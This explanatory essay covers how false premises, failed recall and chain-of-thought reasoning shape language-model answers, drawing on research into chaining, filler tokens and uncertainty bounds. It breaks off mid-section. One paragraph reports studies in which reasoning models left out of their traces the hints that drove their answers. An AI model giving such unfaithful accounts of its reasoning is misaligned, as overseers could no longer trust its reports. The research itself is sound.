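# How true and false premises shape the conclusions of reasoning language models

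## What is a premise for a language model, and what does it do with one?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the models behind today's chatbots often answer better if they write out some reasoning first. All reasoning starts from statements that it takes as given. These are its premises, and the statement it arrives at is the conclusion. Here is a small argument with two premises:

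- Paris is the capital of France.
- Paris has an oceanic climate.
- So the capital of France has an oceanic climate.

Now put Cogolin, a town of about 12,000 people in the south-east of the country, in the place of Paris:

- Cogolin is the capital of France.
- Cogolin has a Mediterranean climate.
- So the capital of France has a Mediterranean climate.

The second premise is still true (Cogolin does have that climate), and the step to the conclusion is as good as before. The false first premise is enough to make the conclusion false.

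Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Both arguments above are valid, but only the one about Paris is sound. A valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that runs from "all toasters are items made of gold" and "all items made of gold are time-travel devices" to the conclusion that all toasters are time-travel devices.

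A false premise can also lead to a true conclusion by luck. Plouisy is a village in Brittany with an oceanic climate. Someone who believes Plouisy is the capital of France can validly conclude that the capital has an oceanic climate, which is true of Paris. People who grade language models only on their final answers can't detect this kind of mistake.

Strictly speaking, validity is a standard for deductive arguments, which are meant to guarantee their conclusions. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* contrasts these with inductive arguments, whose premises give only some grounds for the conclusion. Much of what models write is inductive, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. A false premise damages these arguments too, though the effect is less clear-cut.

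### Where the premises come from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the token at each position in an enormous body of text, and after its predictions are compared with the actual tokens, the weights are adjusted slightly to make those tokens more probable.

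Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears all over the web in many wordings, and a model predicts this text better if it gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is". Training therefore pushes the weights towards doing that. The model holds the fact as a tendency to continue certain texts in certain ways, not as an entry in a table. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without documents or search. The term "knowledge" is loose here, because next-word prediction doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

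The other source of premises is the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts to write, such as a question, instructions or pasted documents. One argument can draw on both sources. If a user writes "Assume that Cogolin is the capital of France; what climate does the capital have?", the first premise comes from the prompt, and the model has to supply the climate of Cogolin from its weights. A prompt can also contain a presupposition, a premise that it takes for granted without asserting it. For example, the question "When did Cogolin become the capital of France?" presupposes that it did.

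To study a false premise in the weights, researchers can insert one through synthetic document finetuning. They generate many machine-written documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news reports, that all treat a chosen claim as true, and then train the model further on them. False statements in the weights can also form a coherent error, meaning that they all follow one consistent rule. A model that names every country's largest port as its capital has a coherent error, whereas a model that gets the capital of France and the boiling point of ethanol wrong has made two unrelated mistakes.

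### Writing the steps down

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the question about the capital's climate to illustrate what a written step can do. A model might learn from Wikipedia, where pages on countries usually name the capital and pages on cities usually describe the climate, but a country's page seldom mentions its capital's climate. The model might still answer the question in one go, but it would probably do better if it first wrote "the capital of France is Paris".

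The intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. The classic demonstration is by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples (eight for most of the maths tests) in the prompt before each question, without changing the models' weights. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when the example included the steps.

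On GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. Models well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with plain prompting.

Unlike the apple problem, other questions in the same experiments did not state all their premises. For the question of whether a pear would sink in water, the researchers wrote a worked answer: the density of a pear is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water, so a pear would float. In another example, the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is implausible because Moutinho is a soccer player and the NFC championship is part of American football. The questions don't include the pear's density or Moutinho's sport. A model that follows these examples on new questions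 has to find such premises in its weights. PaLM 540B scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, the benchmark with the pear question, where the previous best was 69.4%. It scored 95.4% on the sports sentences, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. After writing "the capital of France is Paris", the model is continuing a text about Paris, and it can use what its weights encode about the weather there. If it had written "the capital of France is Cogolin", it would continue a text about Cogolin in the same way. Each written step becomes a premise for the steps after it, and nothing in the text marks whether that step is true. The order of reasoning and answer also matters. When Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA 137B, another Google model, to give its answer before its reasoning, it did about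 as well as with no reasoning.

Wei and colleagues also read some of LaMDA's reasoning chains by hand. Of 50 chains that ended in the right answer, 48 were correct throughout and two reached it by coincidence, as in the Plouisy case. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a calculator error or one missing step, and the rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. They listed "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths" among the limits of their method.

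A reasoning model is a language model whose training, usually by reinforcement learning, makes it write a long chain of thought before it answers, without needing worked examples. This chain of thought is called a reasoning trace. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. In outline, developers take an ordinary language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that has to pass tests. The model tries each question several times, and each complete attempt, including both reasoning and answer, is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly penalize a false step on the way to a right answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable.

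Traces often contain words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", which *When2Think* (2026) treats as rough markers of a change of direction. A change that withdraws an earlier step is called backtracking. A model that writes "Wait, Cogolin is not the capital" has backtracked, but the earlier sentence remains in the text it is continuing.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace can mislead readers about how the model got its answer, even where it improves performance. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied open reasoning models working on maths questions and found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. So a model may state a premise in its trace that its answer doesn't depend on, or leave out one that the answer does depend on.

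### What it means for a model to believe something

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a short argument that it can: a model that can tell you the capital of France knows what it is, and to know something is to believe it. An obvious objection is that the model merely predicts text well and has no internal state that represents France. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence. They call the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual experiments might fail to measure such confidence even if it exists.

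For the study of premises, it is enough to say that a model believes a claim if it states the claim, applies it in related tasks and defends it. This definition describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. One right answer does not satisfy it, since a model that names Paris as the capital of France in a quiz but addresses a letter for the French government to Cogolin has no settled belief about the capital. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) goes beyond behaviour and proposes four criteria that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

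There is decent evidence that the behavioural notion describes something real, at least in strong models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with an unknown result. They gave each model 16 different requests about every case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.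 The inferred belief also changed as a model reasoned, so it may belong to one point in the reasoning trace of a single run rather than to the model as such.

All of those cases concerned yes-or-no questions with uncertain answers. The result might carry over to settled facts, such as the name of a capital, but that is only a reasonable guess.

### Three ways to reach a wrong answer

Suppose a model says the capital of France has a Mediterranean climate. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, but calling it that doesn't explain what went wrong.

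The model's weights may encode a false premise. For example, the model may treat it as true that Cogolin is the capital, then reason from that premise without error.

Or it may have made a bad inference, such as concluding that the capital of France has a Mediterranean climate because Paris is the capital and France has a Mediterranean coast. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow. The course notes *Philosophy 112* call this "bad reasoning from good information", and give an example in which it also reaches a true conclusion. Some ducks are birds, and no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. The conclusion is true, but the premises allow for other ducks that are mammals.

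The remaining possibility is that the model has stored the right fact but fails to recall it. This is common for rarer facts, though it sounds odd for Paris. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail to answer which band played its first gig there.

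To distinguish facts a model had not encoded from facts it had encoded but could not recall, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right on either task. To count a fact as known, they required the model to pass four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, the share fell to 11–12%. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6%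 from the most-read. Small models encode far fewer facts. Gemma3 with 1 billion parameters had not encoded 85% of them. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the encoding figures are probably higher than they would be for other sources.

A reader can often catch a bad inference from the trace alone, without knowing anything about France, but needs outside knowledge to spot a false premise. The premise looks the same in the trace whether the model believes it or made it up after failing to recall the truth, and later steps build on it either way. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that traces with hallucinated facts in their intermediate steps were more likely to end in a wrong answer. If someone rephrases the question, a model that merely failed to recall Paris may come up with it, while a model that believes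 the answer is Cogolin will keep saying Cogolin.

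## Why does reasoning help when it adds no new information?

A model that reasons without search or documents has the same prompt and weights at the end of its chain of thought as at the start, yet its answers often improve. Prystawski and colleagues think this happens because of how training text distributes facts. A document usually covers a few closely related things, so some facts appear together very often in training and others never do. Reasoning connects two facts that never appeared together through a third that appeared with both.

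### Chaining two links

Suppose some training documents relate A to B and others relate B to C, but no document mentions A and C together. If B captures everything that A can tell us about C, probability theory supplies the missing link:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Here P(C | A) is the probability of C given A, and Σ means adding up the results for every possible value of B.

The following example is invented. A is whether a patient carries a certain gene variant, B is whether the patient's liver makes too little of an enzyme, and C is whether a standard dose of some drug causes side effects. Genetics papers discuss the variant and the enzyme, while prescribing guides discuss the enzyme and the side effects. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the true probabilities are:

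- P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, so 90% of patients with the variant have too little enzyme.
- P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8, so 80% of patients with too little enzyme get side effects.
- P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.2, so 20% of the other patients get them too.

For a patient with the variant, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model whose training data never included the variant and the side effects together, and which has to answer at once, has little to use except the overall rate of side effects. If half of all patients get them, its answer is 0.5. Chaining moves the answer from 0.5 to the correct 0.74 without adding any new facts.

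Now suppose training taught the link between enzyme and side effects backwards, perhaps because many documents confused the drug with another one that activates the enzyme. The model then has the two probabilities swapped, with 0.2 in place of 0.8 and 0.8 in place of 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The correct probability is still 0.74, so the reasoned answer is twice as far off as the guess.

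| What the model has learned | Its answer | Distance from 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Both links correctly, and it chains them | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both links correctly, but it answers at once | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| The enzyme–side-effect link backwards, and it chains | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Both links backwards, and it chains | 0.74 | 0 |

The model does the same arithmetic correctly in all three rows where it chains, and only the premises differ. In the last row, two false premises cancel out, as in the Plouisy case, but with numbers.

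The formula also assumes that B captures everything relevant. If the variant also caused side effects by another route, such as through the kidneys, chaining through the enzyme would give a wrong answer even though both links are true.

### What a single chain of thought does

A language model normally writes one value for B, such as "this patient probably has too little enzyme", and continues from there instead of writing out this sum. Prystawski and colleagues compare several estimators, or ways of getting a probability from a model. Here q denotes the probabilities that the model itself assigns.

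The direct estimator is simply q(C | A), the model's probability for C straight after it reads A.

The scaffolded estimator makes the model fill in the variables between A and C first. It samples a value for B from q(B | A), adds the value to the text, and only then gives its probability for C. The researchers repeat this M times and take the average:

estimate = (1/M) × [q(C | b₁, A) + q(C | b₂, A) + … + q(C | bₘ, A)]

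Each b is one of M sampled values of B. A third estimator, free generation, is closer to ordinary chain of thought because the model also chooses which variables to write down before it reaches C.

In the invented example, a trace in which the enzyme is low leads to an estimate of 0.8, and a trace in which it is normal leads to 0.2. No single trace gives 0.74, but the average over many traces does, because the enzyme is low in nine in ten of them. In the experiments described below, the chained estimates had a larger error than direct prediction when the researchers drew only one or two samples, and a smaller error when they averaged over more than three. They note that this averaging resembles self-consistency, a method in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

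Averaging reduces only the variation between traces. If the assumed link between the enzyme and side effects is backwards, adding more traces brings the average closer to 0.26.

### The theorem

Prystawski and colleagues prove that chaining beats direct prediction in a simplified setting. The variables form a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Yₙ, in which each one depends only on the one before it. The training data contain only pairs of neighbours, and every pair is equally common. The learner then settles on the distribution q that minimises

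R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which is low when q gives a high probability to what actually occurs. The training data has distribution p, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every sequence the same probability. The u term keeps the learner's probabilities from becoming too extreme.

The proof uses the fact that the q that minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropies is the weighted average of the two distributions. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is therefore a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess, 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of values a variable can take. For variables that are not neighbours, the data contain nothing, so only the u term applies and the direct estimate is exactly 1/|X|.

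Chaining several such mixtures produces another mixture. On average, the chained estimate equals λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × 1/|X|, for some λ between 0 and 1. Its distance from the truth is therefore (1 − λ) times the distance of the direct estimate, and its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times as large. (If the true probability happens to be 1/|X|, both estimates are exact.)

Suppose the model's estimate for each link in the invented example is a mixture of 90% the true probability and 10% an even guess. Its estimates are then 0.86 instead of 0.9, 0.77 instead of 0.8 and 0.23 instead of 0.2. Chaining them gives 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23, or about 0.69. Here λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the error is about 0.05, compared with 0.24 for an even guess. Each further link would multiply λ by another 0.9, so in this setting the benefit shrinks as chains get longer but never disappears.

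The proof also assumes that, for each link, the probabilities of a given outcome add up to 1 across the possible values of the variable before it, as 0.8 and 0.2 do here. Real facts will seldom meet this condition. The researchers could relax it if the learner fell back on base rates instead of an even guess, and they report that trained models tend to do so. If 30% of patients got side effects, such a model would guess 0.3. The theory does not explain why transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, fall back on base rates.

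"Truth" in this theorem means the distribution that produced the training data, and the proof does not require those data to describe the world correctly. If a model's training text had the enzyme link backwards throughout, 0.26 would count as the true probability, and the theorem would guarantee that reasoning brings the model's estimate closer to it.

### A test in artificial worlds

To test whether real networks behave this way, the researchers built artificial worlds in the form of Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. Each net had 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 randomly placed arrows. The researchers favoured strong influences when setting the probabilities, because with weak ones a model could score well by always giving the base rate.

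They generated 100 nets. In each net, they found the 50 pairs of unconnected variables with the highest mutual information and held out 25 of them, so that no training sample contained both variables in a held-out pair. They kept the ten nets whose held-out pairs had the highest mutual information, drew a million samples from each, and trained small transformers (about 33 million parameters) from scratch, each on a single net.

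A training sample was a short list such as "X17=0, X92=0, X13=0". In the local condition, each sample covered a random variable and those within a few arrows of it, but the researchers dropped about a fifth of these at random. They compared this with two other kinds of training data. In one, each sample included nearly all 100 variables. In the other, the samples were local but followed the map of a different net, so the variables in a sample mostly had little to do with each other.

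Both scaffolded and free generation came significantly closer than direct prediction to the true probabilities for held-out pairs when the models were trained on the right local groups. Free generation had no substantial advantage when the training samples were nearly complete. Models trained on the wrong groups never learned reliable links to chain together, and their direct answers stayed close to the base rates.

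Further comparisons support this explanation. For strongly related pairs that did appear together in local training samples, direct prediction was already almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. When the researchers made a model fill in irrelevant variables before the target, it did about as well as with no intermediate steps, so in these small models the benefit did not come from writing more text. When the intermediate variables were not prescribed, models with local training wrote enough of them to block every path between the starting variable and the target 70% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on the wrong groups of variables.

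Learning from local data with reasoning also took less training. Free generation reached its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens of local training. A model that saw almost everything at once, including the held-out pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to reach the same accuracy when answering directly.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose nets with strong hidden connections, which makes the effect easier to see. They also didn't train a model on a backwards link, so that half of the example comes from arithmetic. Still, a network that chains whatever links it has learned would presumably chain false ones too.

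The theory fits best when a model writes its own steps without worked examples in the prompt. Worked examples may also help for other reasons. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) offers an alternative account, in which adding text with the same purpose as the prompt makes that purpose less ambiguous.

### The same gap in full-size language models

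In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a very similar pattern with facts in plain English. They finetuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the 693 triples of names, the training data included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. On these, all four models did well if they could first write the connecting fact, such as that Russ is married to Hay. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall both facts perfectly.

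The researchers suggest that writing "Hay" makes such a difference because the name plays two separate roles in training, as the output of a question about Russ and as the input to a question about birthplaces. The internal form that is good for producing the name may be no use for looking up facts about Hay. Once the model has written the name, it reads it back as an input like any other word. This is a hypothesis, but the researchers did rule out one simpler explanation, that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, so the fact about Russ must come from an earlier layer than the fact about Hay. Forcing Llama to store the facts in that order didn't help.

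Llama 3 8B did combine two facts without writing out any reasoning, at least some of the time, when both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also got about 20% of questions right when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training. For example, it could learn that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then name Scala's real creator.

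Stronger models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" and allowed no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly and 7% of the three-step ones.

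However, a model can answer such a question correctly without chaining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because Johansson's name often appeared near those words in its training data. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

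### Why it helps with one-step questions too

Chaining can't fully explain why reasoning helps, because reasoning also helps with questions that have no steps to chain, such as who wrote a particular book. Gekhman and colleagues studied this with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off. The weights are the same either way, so any difference comes from the reasoning. The study used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow templates such as "Who is [X] married to?".

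The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. A model that is right 5% of the time on a question has a pass@1 of 0.05, but its pass@100 is about 0.99 if the attempts are independent. Pass@k stayed higher with reasoning than without it up to 100 attempts, often by a growing margin. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled it. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the scores with and without it should have converged as k grew. Reasoning therefore produced correct answers that the model almost never gave without it.

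Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question in their tests of recall and found that thinking made the models trained for it more consistent, meaning that a higher share of the answers to a given question was correct. Reasoning therefore seems unlikely to help mainly by making the guesses more varied, so that at least one is correct.

They also found that the benefit depends heavily on what a model has already stored. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The gains were greatest where recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20.1 percentage points on facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions (such as "Which band played its first gig at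 this club?") and 12 on direct ones. Given a list of choices, most models could already answer reversed questions about as easily as direct ones, so they had stored the link but had difficulty recalling it.

The two groups agree that thinking helps a model access knowledge it already has. Calderon and colleagues show where thinking helps, and Gekhman and colleagues tried to find out how. Breaking questions into parts did not explain the benefit. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions have only one step, and the more complex ones did not benefit more, although there were too few of them to be sure.

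#### The "Let me think." test

Reasoning may help simply by letting a model do more computation. The model does a fixed amount for each token, so the total grows with the length of the text before the answer. To test this, researchers replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 0.206 without reasoning, 0.262 with this meaningless text, and about 0.279 with its real traces. On EntityQuestions, the scores were 0.457, 0.554, and about 0.569. The scores with real traces come from slightly smaller sets of questions. The meaningless text accounted for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

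Part of the benefit of repeating "Let me think." might come from the reasoning mode itself, if the model had more training in that mode. To test this, the researchers wrote the phrase only once. The model did worse than with the repeated version, so length matters too. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, the benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined. No length of filler fully matched real reasoning across the range of k.

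In one reported case, the model had to say when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It wrongly answered 2019 without reasoning and correctly answered 2018 with it, though the trace contained little beyond a restatement of the question and a plan to search. The repeated filler also led to 2018, but the single sentence did not.

#### The priming test

The reasoning traces often listed facts related to the question, though they rarely contained arguments. The researchers suspected that these facts make the right answer easier to retrieve, just as thinking about one thing can bring a related one to mind. They call this factual priming.

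They had another model extract the facts from each trace, removing any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the list back to Gemini-2.5-Flash, either as background in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on. Each version had a control of about the same length made of meaningless sentences. In both cases, Gemini performed considerably better with the facts than with the control. On EntityQuestions, a short list in place of the trace worked as well as full reasoning.

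The model wrongly answered Jitari Malla when asked to name the 10th king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, its trace listed all ten kings. Researchers then gave it that trace without the line about the 10th king, and it correctly answered Birendra. When they replaced the trace with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

The names of nine kings make the model more likely to give a particular name for the tenth, but they don't logically imply it, so they are premises only in a loose sense. Priming differs from the gene example in this way, but in both, a false fact can push the model towards a wrong answer.

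Models do not always reason about facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) told models that already reason by default to think step by step. With this instruction, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of factual questions. The instruction did not help with maths, perhaps because models are usually trained to reason largely on maths problems. Ma and Hewitt also found that further reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more.

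### Do the written steps cause the answer?

If filler such as "Let me think." can provide much of the benefit of a real trace, the words in a trace may matter less than they seem to. Gekhman and colleagues note that earlier tests, by Wei and colleagues in 2022 and another team in 2023, found that filler had no effect. It does help newer models, even some that had no special training to reason.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what happens inside two language models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, when rows of dots or a counting sequence come between a question and its answer. This filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Filler placed before the question made no difference.

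They then used a technique called the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state at a given layer and position into the token that state makes most likely. When the question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, one number appeared at the early dots, the other at later dots, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still present but the total was missing. In those cases the model had true premises but failed to combine them, and a reader could not have seen this from the dots.

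When the model wrote out its reasoning, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values were spread out in the same order as when the model answers directly. So the dots seem to stretch out the model's usual process for answering directly, rather than let it work through the written steps silently.

The benefits of filler are limited and vary between models. A very large Qwen model, for example, improved slightly on letter puzzles but not on addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. The largest gains were 13 percentage points, but they depended on the model, the task and even the filler. A list of animals might help where Fibonacci numbers did not. In one multiplication test,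 filler still helped after the researchers had blocked its access to the question, so the benefit there didn't come from using the filler to work on that particular problem. Extra computation may therefore be only part of the explanation for filler results, including those with "Let me think." Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler helped less than ordinary chain of thought.

Besides doing less than it appears to, a trace can leave out what influenced the answer. Brauer and colleagues review several studies that show this. In one, researchers put hints in the prompt, and reasoning models that relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time, although in some settings they mentioned it much more often. In another, models gave plausible reasons for answers they had picked because of a pattern in the examples. Baherwani and colleagues cite a finding by Boppana and colleagues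 that a model's final answer can sometimes be read from its internal states long before the trace gives any sign of it, so the rest of such a trace is more like a write-up of the answer than a search for it.

But there is good evidence that the content of the steps often matters. Without a written step, the models in the Russ and Hay experiment couldn't connect the two facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash did better with real facts than with filler of the same length. Some researchers also argue that when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggle to keep what they are doing out of the text.

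Why reasoning helps probably depends on how much the model could have done without writing. If it can nearly answer a question in one go, almost any text may be enough, and the steps it writes might have little to do with the answer. If it has to connect facts it learned separately, it makes the connection in the text, so changing a written step should change the answer. Most real questions probably fall in between, and nobody has a reliable way to tell where from the trace alone.

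A false premise can do harm whether or not the reasoning is written out. Brauer and colleagues came close to showing this for unwritten reasoning when they copied the internal states of the dots from one question into another, leaving the visible row of dots unchanged. On the systems of equations, the two questions had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, so the model was working with a value that was wrong for its question. Its answer changed 35% of the time, and in 6% of all cases the new answer was the one that followed from the wrong value.

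## How do true and false premises affect the conclusion of a chain of reasoning?

A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if all its premises are true, and a model's premises are seldom all certain. If each premise independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 90% for an argument with five premises and about 67% for one with twenty.

### How uncertainty adds up

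The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty in the premises of an argument affects its conclusion. The uncertainty of a statement is the probability that it is false, so a premise with a probability of 0.98 has an uncertainty of 0.02. In a 1975 paper, Adams and Levine state the basic theorem that, in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

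U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Suppes (1966). The result holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of each premise's chance of being false.

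If five premises each have a probability of 0.98, their uncertainties add up to 0.10, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With 20 such premises, this minimum falls to 0.60, and with 50 it falls to zero.

In a valid argument, the conclusion's probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. It reaches that maximum only if no two premises are ever false together and every false premise makes the conclusion false too. This happens in the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the premise that a particular ticket will lose has a 0.001 probability of being false. These probabilities add up to 1 across all 1,000 tickets, and the premises together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

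If a chain of reasoning has 20 premises, each true with a probability of 0.98 and independent of the others, all 20 are true with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. This is higher than if the errors never coincided, because when some errors fall in the same cases, more cases have none. If the premises are always true together or false together, perhaps because the model learned them all from one document, the probability is 0.98.

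Some arguments also have more premises than they need. Suppose you conclude that you can visit a museum by bus today because the museum is open and the number 4 and number 7 buses are both running, though either bus would do. If the uncertainty is 0.02 for the museum and 0.10 for each bus, adding them up bounds the uncertainty of the conclusion at 0.22. Adams and Levine proved a tighter bound that gives less weight to premises that aren't essential. The museum premise counts in full, because the argument fails without it. Each bus premise counts half, because you would have to remove both to break the argument. The tighter bound is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.12. A chain of thought has this kind of redundancy if it works out the same figure in two ways, but not if every step depends on the one before.

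### When a chain beats a direct answer

Adams's theorem assumes valid reasoning, but language models also make invalid inferences. A simple model covers both false premises and invalid inferences. A step is right if any new premise in it is true and the step follows from what came before. Let r be the probability that a step is right, given that all the steps before it are. A chain of n steps then has probability rⁿ of containing no mistake, and we assume for now that a chain without mistakes always ends in the right answer.

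A chain with a mistake can also end in the right answer. Two errors may cancel out, the answer may not depend on the false step, or the model may notice the error and correct it. If b is the probability of a right answer after at least one mistake, and d is the model's accuracy when it answers directly, reasoning is worthwhile when

rⁿ + (1 − rⁿ) × b > d

When d is above b, this is the same as rⁿ > (d − b) / (1 − b). The table shows how reliable each step has to be if b is 0.1. The first two values of d are Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy without reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of those questions have no steps to chain, so the values are only examples of realistic accuracy on hard and moderately hard questions. The third value represents an easy question.

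| Accuracy of a direct answer (d) | r needed with 5 steps | r needed with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.206 | 0.652 | 0.899 |
| 0.457 | 0.831 | 0.955 |
| 0.95 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

A five-step chain is worthwhile on the hard questions even when a third of steps are wrong, but barely worthwhile on the easy one when one step in a hundred is wrong. If flawed chains are more accurate than direct answers (b is higher than d), reasoning helps however unreliable the steps are.

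### Voting and shared errors

Self-consistency, or taking the most common answer from many traces, works well against random errors. If each trace has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the traces err independently, the majority answer from 21 traces is right about 97% of the time.

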